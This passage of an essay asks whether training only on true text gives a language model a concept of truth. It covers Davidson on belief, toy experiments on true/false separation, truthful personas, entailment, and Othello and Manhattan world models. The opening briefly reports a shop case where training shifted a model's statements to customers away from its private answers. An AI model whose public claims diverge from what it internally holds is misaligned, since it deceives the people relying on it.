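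They also raise a problem for the claim that rewarding true answers gives a model's internal states the aim of truth. Hofweber and colleagues assume that these states have the right causal connection to the text the model produces. In the shop, training weakened that connection by changing the model's statements to customers much more than its private answers. Rewarding accuracy could weaken it in the other direction, by improving the model's public answers while leaving its internal states largely unchanged.

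The probability *p*, which the index calls a belief, is another of the model's outputs, given in response to a different kind of question. Hofweber and colleagues' measure of strength of belief also relies on how probable the model makes "yes" and "no". If they are right that a pretrained model has no beliefs, then a low score before feedback training would show that two kinds of output agreed, not that the model cared about truth.

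## The view that a concept of truth needs falsehood to contrast with

Another objection to true-only training is that it leaves out the errors that truth has to be contrasted with. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody can believe something without understanding that they might be wrong. Researchers have found a statistical parallel in small models, which may learn to separate true from false only if their training text contains enough falsehood to make the separation useful.

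### Belief and the possibility of error

Davidson argues in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that having a belief requires understanding that one could be mistaken, and so requires grasping the contrast between true and false belief. In *Rational Animals*, he illustrates this with surprise, which, unlike being startled, requires beliefs. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds nothing. If he simply stopped believing in the coin, he would have changed his mind but would not yet be surprised. To be surprised, he has to notice the difference between his earlier belief and his current one, which means thinking of the earlier belief as false.

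Davidson holds that having any beliefs requires having many, and that anyone with that many will sometimes be surprised in this way. So every believer has the concept of belief, and with it the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. By this standard, the dog that runs behind the sofa for its ball has no belief about the ball. Davidson accepts that we explain dogs' behavior by their beliefs, and that we often have no better explanation. But someone who knew nothing about engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile in the same way, and would be wrong.

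He then argues that only creatures with language can have the concept of belief. Suppose Smith says "It's raining" on a dry day. A listener has to decide whether Smith means something unusual by the words or is wrong about the weather. Davidson thinks we understand belief through cases like this, where what a speaker holds true differs from what is true. If speakers held only true sentences true, a listener could work out their language by assuming they were always right. But real speakers make mistakes, and Davidson says that error is what gives belief its point. He also thinks most of anyone's beliefs must be true, because we can recognise a mistake as being about the earth only if the person is right about many other things.

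A corpus of only true statements is close to the case that Davidson sets aside. A model can learn what the sentences in it mean without needing the idea that an author is wrong, at least when authors speak in their own voice.

The model makes errors during training. Early on, it may give "Lyon" a high probability where the text has "Paris", and researchers call the resulting penalty "surprisal". The training program compares the prediction with the text and adjusts the model, which then makes a different prediction. This resembles the change of mind that Davidson says is not enough for surprise, since nothing in the process requires the model to represent its old prediction as false.

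Davidson's argument requires that the contrast between belief and truth can come only from communication, and he admits that he doesn't know how to show this. He offers an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance, because measuring distance requires a second viewpoint. Similarly, he suggests, two creatures that talk about the same object give each other a second viewpoint on it, which gives them the idea of how the object really is.

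### Infants and animals

The main objection to Davidson is that infants and animals seem to believe things without having a concept of belief. Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that Davidson fails to show that belief requires language, however one understands "concept of belief".

On a demanding reading, someone has the concept if they can understand that another person's belief is false. Most developmental psychologists think children can do this from about age four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they believe what they say. Some newer experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If so, the concept doesn't require language, so one of Davidson's premises is false either way.

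On a less demanding reading, someone has the concept if they understand that the world can differ from how they take it to be. Davidson offers surprise as the test, and Roskies replies that infants pass it. In experiments by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched one toy and then a second go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Davidson could answer that the infants were startled rather than surprised, since a longer look doesn't show that they thought of their earlier expectation as false. But then he could no longer use surprise as evidence that a creature has the concept, because he would need to know whether it has the concept before he could tell that it was surprised rather than startled.

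Other philosophers have tried to save part of Davidson's position. Couto (2022) reads him as claiming only that we could never *confirm* that a creature without language thinks, even if it does. *Animal Belief* (2000) criticizes his argument as inadequate but defends his conclusion, on the grounds that a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world.

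The ability to tell these changes apart matters for true-only training. A corpus might contain "Barack Obama is the president" from 2010 and "Joe Biden is the president" from 2022, both true when written. When two assertions in a true-only corpus seem to conflict, they always concern different times, places or people. In ordinary text, a reader also has to consider that one of them may be wrong.

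The examples of infants and animals make it hard to accept that all belief requires a grasp of error. An infant might expect two toys without thinking about whether its expectation is true. But a concept of truth does require a contrast with falsehood, because it includes the thought that one's own view could be wrong. A learner can also get that contrast from sources other than false statements. In the coin example, nobody says anything false, and the contrast comes from a false belief about what is in an empty pocket.

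### What tracking truth is worth to a predictor

Any reason for a language model to distinguish true from false has to come from its training text. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how strong this reason is in a very simple artificial language. Each training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability *ρ*, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the list of all attributes, as in "France Cairo Japan Oslo". So the two statements are either both true or both false, unless a random draw happens to be correct.

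Suppose a model has memorized every correct attribute and has to predict the last word. It can ignore the first statement, or use it to work out whether the example is true or random, which is a single hidden bit.

Let *A* be the number of possible attributes, and suppose that *A* is large. A model that ignores the bit does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of about *ρ* and dividing the rest equally, so that each other attribute gets (1 − *ρ*)/*A*. Its average penalty is

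−*ρ* log *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log((1 − *ρ*)/*A*),

which equals

−*ρ* log *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log(1 − *ρ*) + (1 − *ρ*) log *A*.

A model that knows the bit pays nothing when the example is true, because it is certain of the answer. When the example is random, it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all *A* attributes, for a penalty of log *A*. Its average penalty is therefore (1 − *ρ*) log *A*. Subtracting this from the other model's penalty leaves

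*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log(1 − *ρ*).

This is the binary entropy of *ρ*, a standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. With base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit, equal to about 0.69 in natural-log units. At *ρ* = 0.5, tracking truth saves 1 bit per example, the most it can save. It saves about 0.08 bits at *ρ* = 0.99, about 0.011 at *ρ* = 0.999, and nothing at *ρ* = 1, where every statement is true.

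Most of the reduction in loss comes from the rare false examples. With *ρ* = 0.99 and 512 attributes, when a random attribute appears, the model that ignores the bit has usually given it a probability of about 0.01/512, for a loss of 15.6 bits. The model that uses the bit has given it 1/512, for a loss of 9 bits. This 6.6-bit difference arises in only one example in a hundred, but it recurs many thousands of times during training.

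### What the small models learned

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small models on this language to see whether the models would take advantage of the saving. The main experiment used a one-layer model, 512 subjects, 512 attributes and *ρ* = 0.99. During training, they repeatedly fitted a probe to predict whether an example was true. They fitted and tested the probe on equal numbers of true and false examples, so it couldn't succeed by always outputting "true".

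The model learned in two stages. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples, it had memorized the facts and was predicting the correct attribute in over 99% of true examples. It predicted the correct attribute just as confidently in false examples, where that prediction was usually wrong. The probe suddenly began to work only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the correct attribute after a false statement, so the new internal state was affecting its predictions.

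The separation still appeared at *ρ* = 0.999, though it took longer. When *ρ* was 1, it didn't appear at all.

These results fit the view that truth needs a contrast, but they also show that a little contrast is enough, since one false example in a thousand still produced the separation. If a filter removed 99% of the falsehoods from a corpus, training on what remained could still reward a model for tracking truth. The thought experiment is a special case because it removes all of them.

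### When every statement is true

A simplified version of the model did separate true from false at *ρ* = 1, which one would not expect from this view. The input "France Paris" helps show why. The model's internal vector has one set of entries for words it has read and another for words it might predict. On reading "France", the model raises its prediction of "Paris" and subtracts the entry for having read "France". On reading "Paris", it adds the entry for "France" and lowers its prediction of "Paris". These four changes cancel.

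With "France Tokyo", the changes don't cancel. "France" still raises the prediction of "Paris", but "Tokyo" lowers the prediction of "Tokyo" and adds the entry for "Japan". If each change has size 1, what remains has a squared length of 4, compared with 0 for the true statement. The model then rescales every vector to a fixed length (layer normalization). The vector is shorter after a true statement, so rescaling magnifies everything else in it, including the prediction for the next subject. If that subject is Italy, the model strongly predicts "Rome" after a true statement, but predicts "Paris" and "Rome" equally after "France Tokyo".

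The model can learn this cancellation without seeing any false statements. The simplified model has fixed attention, so it gives equal weight to every word so far when it predicts the next one. When it predicts "Rome", the prediction of "Paris" from earlier in the example is noise. Any of this noise that remains also lengthens the vector, so the component for the right answer is smaller after rescaling. Training on true examples therefore teaches the model to make "Paris" cancel the prediction that "France" produced. Ravfogel and colleagues prove, for an even simpler version of the model, that three training steps are enough to produce this pattern, up to negligible terms, even when *ρ* = 1. The cancellation then fails on false statements, even though there were none in the training data.

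An ordinary language model learns how much to attend to each word. At *ρ* = 1, the first statement doesn't help predict the second, because the subjects are independent and both statements are always true. The easiest way to remove the noise is to ignore the first statement. Ravfogel and colleagues show that training shifts the model's attention towards the current subject. Information about the first statement then never reaches the position where the model makes its prediction, so nothing there separates true from false. They say this may account for the failure at *ρ* = 1 but doesn't explain how models with learned attention come to track truth when *ρ* is lower. The entropy calculation shows that such a model would benefit from tracking truth, but not how it learns to do so during training.

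So the failure at *ρ* = 1 depends on the first statement being useless as well as on the absence of falsehood. In real writing, earlier sentences are almost never useless, even when all of them are true. A model that ignored "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would be worse at predicting the rest of her biography. A model trained on real writing would therefore have to keep attending to earlier statements, and might then register when one didn't match what it had learned. We can't infer from the artificial language either that this would happen or that a large model trained on true text would be unable to tell true from false. The result at *ρ* = 1 shows only that one incentive disappears, and a capacity can arise without an incentive for it.

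The theory of functions limits how much this helps, though. In the fixed-attention model, the cancellation arose because it reduced noise in true examples, and training included no false ones. On Dretske's account, the leftovers could not have the function of indicating falsehood, because learning never made use of their connection to it. They would be like smoke from an engine, which reliably indicates a fault even though the engine wasn't designed to produce it as a warning.

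### Whether falsehoods cluster in ordinary text

The saving also depends on true statements appearing with true ones and false with false. If each statement's truth were independent of its neighbours', knowing that one was false would not help predict whether the next was. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this clustering in 2,913 articles, which they describe as news, where annotators had marked whether each mentioned event was certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the 71,274 mentions were "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

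This evidence is weaker than it looks, because labels of this kind record how an article presents an event. "The strike did not take place" presents the strike as certain not to have happened, but the sentence itself may be true. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, but not that false assertions do. A true-only corpus would keep true denials, along with any tendency they have to cluster.

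The effect is also small. By a rough calculation from these figures, knowing whether one mention is certain-false or certain-true reduces uncertainty about the status of another in the same article by about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.08 bits in the artificial language at *ρ* = 0.99. However, evidence can build up over a whole article, and clustering is probably much stronger on the internet at large, where some sites consist mostly of conspiracy theories.

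In a second test, Ravfogel and colleagues trained somewhat more realistic models on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, such as where people work and what languages they speak. Each example joined two true sentences or two false ones, and 99% of the examples were true. The models again memorized the facts first and separated true from false later. But each model learned only one type of fact, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would treat false statements about people's jobs and false statements about their languages as having anything in common.

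They also tested Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had learned from ordinary text. The correct final word of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. The researchers then computed the average difference between the model's internal states for true and false sentences, and added it to the model's states. This tended to make the correct word more probable again, even after false sentences. So a model trained on ordinary text behaves as if falsehoods come in groups, and an internal difference between true and false affects what it predicts.

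That doesn't show that it learned the difference the way the small models did. The stages overlapped in Pythia-6.9B, another large model, whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. By step 3,000, the model could complete 24% of the test facts, and a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. By the end of training, the figures were 87.5% and 0.83. The separation in Pythia built up gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that layer normalization produced it. They present their mechanism as one way a model can come to separate true from false, and probably not the only one.

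### Truthful and untruthful sources

Falsehoods might cluster because some sources are less reliable than others. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to recognise groups of sources that tend to be right or wrong about many subjects. The paper calls the shared character of such a group a persona. For example, an encyclopedia and a medical journal cover different topics but share features such as a formal style and agreement on many facts. A model that recognises a truthful persona can use it on topics where it hasn't seen a particular source before.

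To test this, they made up an arithmetic in which each operation has two possible meanings. For example, one operation on 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). For each operation, they chose one meaning at random and called it true. Every equation in the training data began with the name of the "agent" that produced it. In one version of the data, two agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operation, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operations, so no agent was reliable in general.

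Joshi and colleagues trained a small model on each version, then trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be true. They trained the probes on half of the operations and tested them on the other half. The probes did better, and their results varied less, when the data contained generally truthful agents.

A further experiment added agents whose equations covered only three of four operations and tested how the model continued them for the fourth. When the data contained a truthful persona, the model gave the true answer for an agent that had been truthful so far and the false answer for an untruthful one. When the data contained no such persona, the model gave the false answer even for the most truthful of these agents, because the agent most similar to that one was wrong about the fourth operation. The model had seen true answers for every operation in both cases, but it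 needed some agents to be reliably right and others reliably wrong before it could connect the true answers across operations.

On this account, every author in a true-only corpus would be truthful, so a model could not use truthfulness to tell authors apart. Probes also suggested that the small model computed both the true and the false answer to an equation, then chose between them according to the agent. A model trained only on the true meanings might answer correctly every time without choosing truth over falsehood, because it would have no false answer to reject.

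Joshi and colleagues took a larger model, Alpaca, which follows instructions, and trained it further on true answers to questions that often attract popular misconceptions. Its truthfulness on unrelated questions of the same kind rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers instead reduced the automatic score to 10%. Since the training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, the researchers conclude that the model had learned which persona to use. They acknowledge that it might partly have learned simpler habits, since "no" is often the right answer to these questions.

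Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar for toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of the same size on different mixtures of clean web text and toxic text from the forum 4chan. Models trained on more toxic text had an internal representation of toxicity that was easier to separate from other features. They initially produced more toxic text, but adjusting their internal states removed the toxicity more effectively and with less damage to their other abilities. By analogy, some exposure to falsehood could make a model easier to steer towards truth. The analogy is imperfect because toxicity is usually visible in the words, while a false sentence such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" looks just like a true one.

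### What the models contrast

In these experiments, "true" means less than it does in Davidson's essays. Ravfogel and colleagues count as true whichever attribute appears most often with a subject. False attributes are random, so no single falsehood appears as often as the truth. But real falsehoods are often popular. If the model learned from the corpus in which seven passages in ten contain the myth that people use 10% of their brains, it would memorize that claim, and the correct statement would fail to match what it had memorized. The internal difference would then separate common claims in the corpus from rare ones.

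The arithmetic experiment has a related problem. In the version with two truthful and two untruthful agents, the two groups are symmetric. If the researchers had swapped the labels "true" and "false", the training data could have been the same. The model therefore learned that there were two groups, but it could not have learned from the data which one was right.

True-only training would solve this problem, since the most common statement on a subject could no longer be false. But it would also remove the false statements that made it useful for these models to distinguish true from false. To learn that distinction from examples, a model seems to need a corpus that contains both, with true statements in the majority on every subject.

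### Contrast without false assertions

However, a true-only corpus still contains reported falsehoods, and these may supply the contrast. For example, a history of medicine might say, "Doctors believed that stress caused most ulcers, but bacteria cause most of them." This sentence gives the false belief and the fact, and shows that the belief was wrong. In this respect, it supplies the contrast better than a website that asserts that the earth is flat, which gives no sign that it is wrong. This is Davidson's contrast between what someone holds true and what is true, and a true-only corpus could contain millions of examples of it.

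Reported falsehoods also cluster. A book about conspiracy theories describes one after another, so a model that recognises the first as false can better predict the next. If 1% of the examples in the artificial language were reports of false statements, recognising them would be worth 0.08 bits, by the same entropy calculation as before.

But the model might recognise reported falsehoods without considering whether they are false. Words like "myth", "wrongly" and "claimed" usually mark a report, and following these words is easier than comparing each claim with stored facts. Ravfogel and colleagues left such clues out of their artificial language so that the model had to make the comparison. Some real reports also offer few clues. A trial report might say that a witness spent Tuesday in Lisbon, then continue for a page in plain sentences about the museum he visited and the tram he took. If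 the report had said earlier that the museum was closed on Tuesdays, a model that remembered this would have evidence that the witness's account of the visit was false and that the rest of his testimony might be too. A true-only corpus may teach a model more about falsehood if it contains more writing like this.

Tracking people's views also may not amount to understanding that some are false. *awareness of belief* describes Tom, who thinks that it isn't raining and knows that Molly thinks it is. One of them must be wrong, and some philosophers say it follows that Tom can understand this. Davidson would say that Tom couldn't be aware of the beliefs unless he understood that beliefs can be false. A language model could predict what Tom and Molly would each say about umbrellas without settling whether Tom can understand that one of them is wrong, because their different views are enough to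 explain their different words.

A stricter filter could also remove reported falsehoods, but most of history, law and fiction would go with them. The corpus could still contain true denials, such as "Lyon is not the capital of France". Anyone who understands "not" can work out from this that "Lyon is the capital of France" is false, even if they have never seen it asserted or reported. On the deflationist account, a statement is false exactly when its negation is true, and there is little more to falsehood than that. A model that learned to use negation from true sentences would then have what it needed to pick out false ones.

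True denials alone would not give the model examples of anybody being wrong. "Lyon is not the capital of France" contrasts two statements, whereas in Davidson's example of the empty pocket, the contrast is between the world and what he had believed about it a moment before. True denials could teach a model to sort statements into true and false, and accounts of other people's mistakes could teach it how believers go wrong. To apply the idea of error to itself, the model would also have to treat its own answers as open to the same kind of mistake, and a corpus can describe doing this without giving the model any practice at it.

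## The view that true text carries a model of the world

True statements about the same world must be consistent with each other. If a woman was born in 1901 and died in 1950, every true obituary that gives her age at death will give it as 48 or 49. If thousands of people write truthfully about driving around France, a single map fits all their accounts. A model that had worked out the map could predict the towns along a route nobody had described, which memorising each account separately wouldn't help it do.

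On a hopeful view of true-only training, a language model should learn to represent the facts, because they are the best guide to the next word, and should gain a grasp of truth by doing so. Representing the facts helps prediction more in a true-only corpus, where the model doesn't also have to predict authors' mistakes. The model could then recognise a false statement as one that doesn't fit the facts it represents, without ever having seen a falsehood.

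### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reject this view. They argue that a system trained only on form (words and their arrangement) has "a priori no way to learn meaning", because meaning connects words to something outside the text. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, retell the parable that made the argument famous. Two people stranded on different islands talk through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows nothing of life on land taps the cable and learns to predict their replies more and more accurately. Bender and Koller claim that the octopus will never grasp what the words mean, however good its predictions become, because it has never been to the world they describe.

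If the islanders were perfectly honest, their signals might become more regular, but the octopus would still have only signals. If Bender and Koller are right, training on only true statements can't give a model a concept of truth, because nobody can grasp that snow is white without knowing what "snow" means.

Gomes and Shyam reply that people are often in the octopus's position. Physicists can't perceive quarks with their unaided senses, but they know a good deal about them from looking at numbers and graphs on a screen. Following the philosopher Alexander Bird, Gomes and Shyam hold that evidence is any knowledge that leads by successful inference to more knowledge, even if it was itself inferred. Kepler inferred his laws from Tycho Brahe's observations, and Newton inferred the law of gravity from Kepler's laws. So if the islanders reported what they knew about all kinds of things, the octopus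 might eventually know about those things too.

On this reply, true-only training has some value, because on Bird's account an inference from an unjustified premise doesn't produce knowledge. But a physicist reading a graph already understands most of the words on it and knows roughly how the detector works, while the octopus starts without understanding any words. The comparison shows that indirect evidence can extend knowledge of the world, but it is less clear that such knowledge could begin with indirect evidence.

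### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word can be about something even if its user has had no contact with that thing. Suppose ants crawling through sand trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, because Gödel proved this, not Peano.

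Luke knows about Peano only from one short article that made the same mistake. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Yet his message is about Peano, which is why it is false. According to externalism, a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Putnam made a similar point about people who can't tell elms from beeches. When they point at an elm and say "This is a beech", they say something false, because they use "beech" for whatever tree the experts use it for.

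A language model is trained on words with histories of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that lack of contact with the world doesn't prevent a model's words from referring to things in it. They don't claim to have shown that the words do refer, because that depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, and membership may require some implicit intention to use words as others do. They compare the model to Izzy, an imaginary person who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If he learned to converse through the screen, most people would say he had joined the community and could talk about Peano.

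If externalism applies to models, their sentences can be true or false, unlike the ants' tracks. But externalism gives no reason to prefer true text. Luke picked up the name from a false sentence, and a model could learn words that refer just as well from a corpus full of errors. Luke's case also shows that having words that refer doesn't help anyone know which sentences are true. A model would have to learn that from how statements support or contradict one another.

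### Learning what follows from what

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, the probabilities of texts reveal which sentences entail which.

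Their simplest version assumes that authors choose at random among the sentences they believe. Let *p*(*xy*) be the probability that a text starts with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*. Then *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*).

Suppose that a third of authors have no cats, a third have one and a third have two, and that the only available sentences are "I have no cats", "I have a cat" (meaning at least one) and "I have two cats". Owners of two cats can choose between two true sentences, while everyone else has only one true sentence available. The probability of "I have two cats. I have a cat." is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12. The probability of "I have two cats. I have two cats." is also 1/12, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

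In the other direction, "I have a cat. I have two cats." again has probability 1/12. But "I have a cat" twice in a row has probability 1/12 + 1/3, or 5/12, because people with only one cat have nothing else to say. These probabilities differ, so "I have a cat" doesn't entail "I have two cats". The difference comes from the people with only one cat, who are also the counterexamples to the entailment.

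Real authors don't choose sentences at random. In the more realistic version, they balance giving information against saving effort, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought speakers do, and therefore avoid redundancy. The condition becomes

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$),

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares adding *y* with stopping. The two are equal when saying *y* after *x* is as pointless as saying *y* twice.

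The result requires an ideal model, whose probabilities are exactly right, including the probability of saying *y* twice. Writers rarely do this, so training does little to make a real model's estimate of that probability accurate. Counting sentences in a corpus wouldn't be practical either. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the number in GPT-3's training data, and that testing ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷.

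The theorem supports true-only training less than it seems to. Merrill and colleagues use "truthful" to mean that authors say what they believe, whether or not it is true. The method also needs authors whose beliefs differ, as the cat owners' do. Suppose that every author knows all the facts of geography and writes about nothing else. Any author who could say "Paris is the capital of France" could also say "The Nile is in Africa", so the simple test would count each sentence as entailing the other. An ideal model of this corpus would separate true from false perfectly, because it would give false sentences a probability of zero. But its probabilities would not show whether one true sentence follows from another or both just happen to be true. Actual true text is more varied, since authors can truthfully report different lives.

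In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the Gricean test on real models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama. On general collections of sentence pairs, the score distinguished entailment from its absence better than chance, and it tended to work better for models that were better at predicting text. But high scores indicated entailment, whereas the theory predicted that low scores would. Pairs that depended on "and" or "or" were an exception and followed the theory.

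The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows, for example when they explain something. The researchers found that the preceding five sentences already entailed 0.24% of the sentences checked in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles. Writers who always avoided redundancy should produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. The models' probabilities therefore carry some information about entailment, but the researchers needed examples with known answers to find out whether high or low values indicated it. An entailed sentence also tends to share words with the one before it, which could make it more probable even if the model doesn't represent the entailment.

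### A board learned from legal moves

It is hard to say exactly what a model of the world learned from ordinary language should contain. In a board game, researchers know the whole world and can compare it with what they find inside the language model. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. In this game, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change squares far from where the player put the disc.

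Their model, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. It saw each game only as a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It hadn't memorised the games. When the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a model trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

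Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe, a small neural network, got 1.7% of squares wrong, against 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, got about a fifth of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes do much better if they look for "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of black and white, so the information was there in a simple form, but not in the categories the researchers had first used. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models on the game and again found that they learned the layout of the board.

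A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity. They adjusted it until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. On average, the predictions contained 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activity was left unchanged. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The model evidently worked out legal moves from its representation of the board. Training on entirely correct text that never described the board had been enough to produce that representation.

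### A map learned from valid routes

Nearly perfect predictions don't always require a model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

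The models were trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, whose streets were represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections between them. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One corpus contained shortest routes, another approximately shortest routes, and a third random walks. Every turn in all three was possible on the real streets.

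Nearly 100% of the models' predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted routes from the random-walk model, it looked little like Manhattan. Some streets ran in impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, since adding errors at the same rate to routes from the true map produced a much more accurate map.

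The models also performed badly when forced to take detours. Without detours, the shortest-route model completed 99% of its journeys legally. This fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model was much more robust, completing 74% of its journeys even with three-quarters of its turns replaced. That fell to 51% when the replacement was always the turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

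Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that none of the models had recovered the street map was wrong for the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the model's internal activity at least 90% of the time. A probe for connections between intersections identified where a legal turn would lead in 89.2% of cases. The model also used the map. When they changed its internal representation of the taxi's position to another intersection, one move from the destination, it usually chose the correct move from there.

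The model sometimes lost track of its position on the map. It stored thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so activity for one could partly activate another. Training included very few journeys that had already run long but were still far from their destination. In those cases, the pattern for the true position grew weak and a wrong one could take over, so the model chose a turn that was legal elsewhere but not at its true position. Strengthening the right pattern after each move raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. A language model might similarly mix up Marie Curie's two Nobel Prizes because it stored both facts correctly but retrieved the wrong one.

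By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on exact shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on approximate shortest routes. The second model had the same design and size as the random-walk model but learned from about a third as many routes, which may explain part of the gap between them. But shortest routes also never show what happens after a wrong turn.

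Othello shows the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained a second model on championship games, where every move was legal and most were good, and it made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. Vafa and colleagues found that this model failed immediately when forced off its preferred moves, while the model trained on random games played almost perfectly. The championship corpus was much smaller, so this comparison is confounded too. Still, both cases suggest that a model learns more about a world from correct examples that range widely over it than from those experts would choose. A true-only corpus of textbook facts could be narrow in the same way as the shortest routes.

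The training task matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes models that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared two models of the same size, both trained on random walks. The probe for connections was right 94.8% of the time for the model with the extra task and 81.9% for the one without it, though the two models' routes were equally correct.

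### Orbits without gravity

Even a model that predicts its world almost perfectly may not have learned the laws behind it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares this gap to the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler could predict where planets would be, but Newton's theory explained why and also applied to other problems. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a model to predict the planets' positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

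They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one mass and not on the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that the researchers had given the true masses, positions and velocities.

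This test was partly unfair. In the simulations, planets didn't pull on one another and the sun hardly moved, so a planet's own mass had no effect on its path. The model needed that mass to calculate the force but could not have learned it from the positions. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses do affect the paths, and the formula was still wrong. They conclude that the models rely on separate rules of thumb for different tasks. They judged this from how the models learned new tasks rather than from their internal activity, and the taxi case shows that a test of behaviour can miss a representation the model has. Their results do show that the model couldn't readily use what it had learned to answer a new question about the same planets.

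As with the corpus of thrown balls, correct predictions didn't require the deeper theory. But a simpler description of these planets can also be true, as Kepler's ellipses are.

### From how things are to what is true

Even if true text gives a model an accurate map of the world, Hofweber and colleagues would deny that the map amounts to belief, because they see it as only a tool for prediction. Having such a map also may not mean that the model represents statements about the world as true or false.

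Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict legal moves, but it need not represent any move *as legal*. To do so, it would need a state that distinguished keeping the rules from breaking them, and its training games contained no illegal moves. A child who had watched only legal games might likewise play correctly without realising that there were rules. In the championship games, experts rarely make terrible moves and never make illegal ones, so training on these games encourages the model to give both a low probability but does little to make it treat them as different kinds of mistake.

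In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues took a Mamba network that had already learned to predict Othello moves and trained it to reconstruct the whole board. It often put discs in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. They describe it as recovering "enough of" the board to work out what could come next. But identifying the legal moves is different from having the idea that they are legal.

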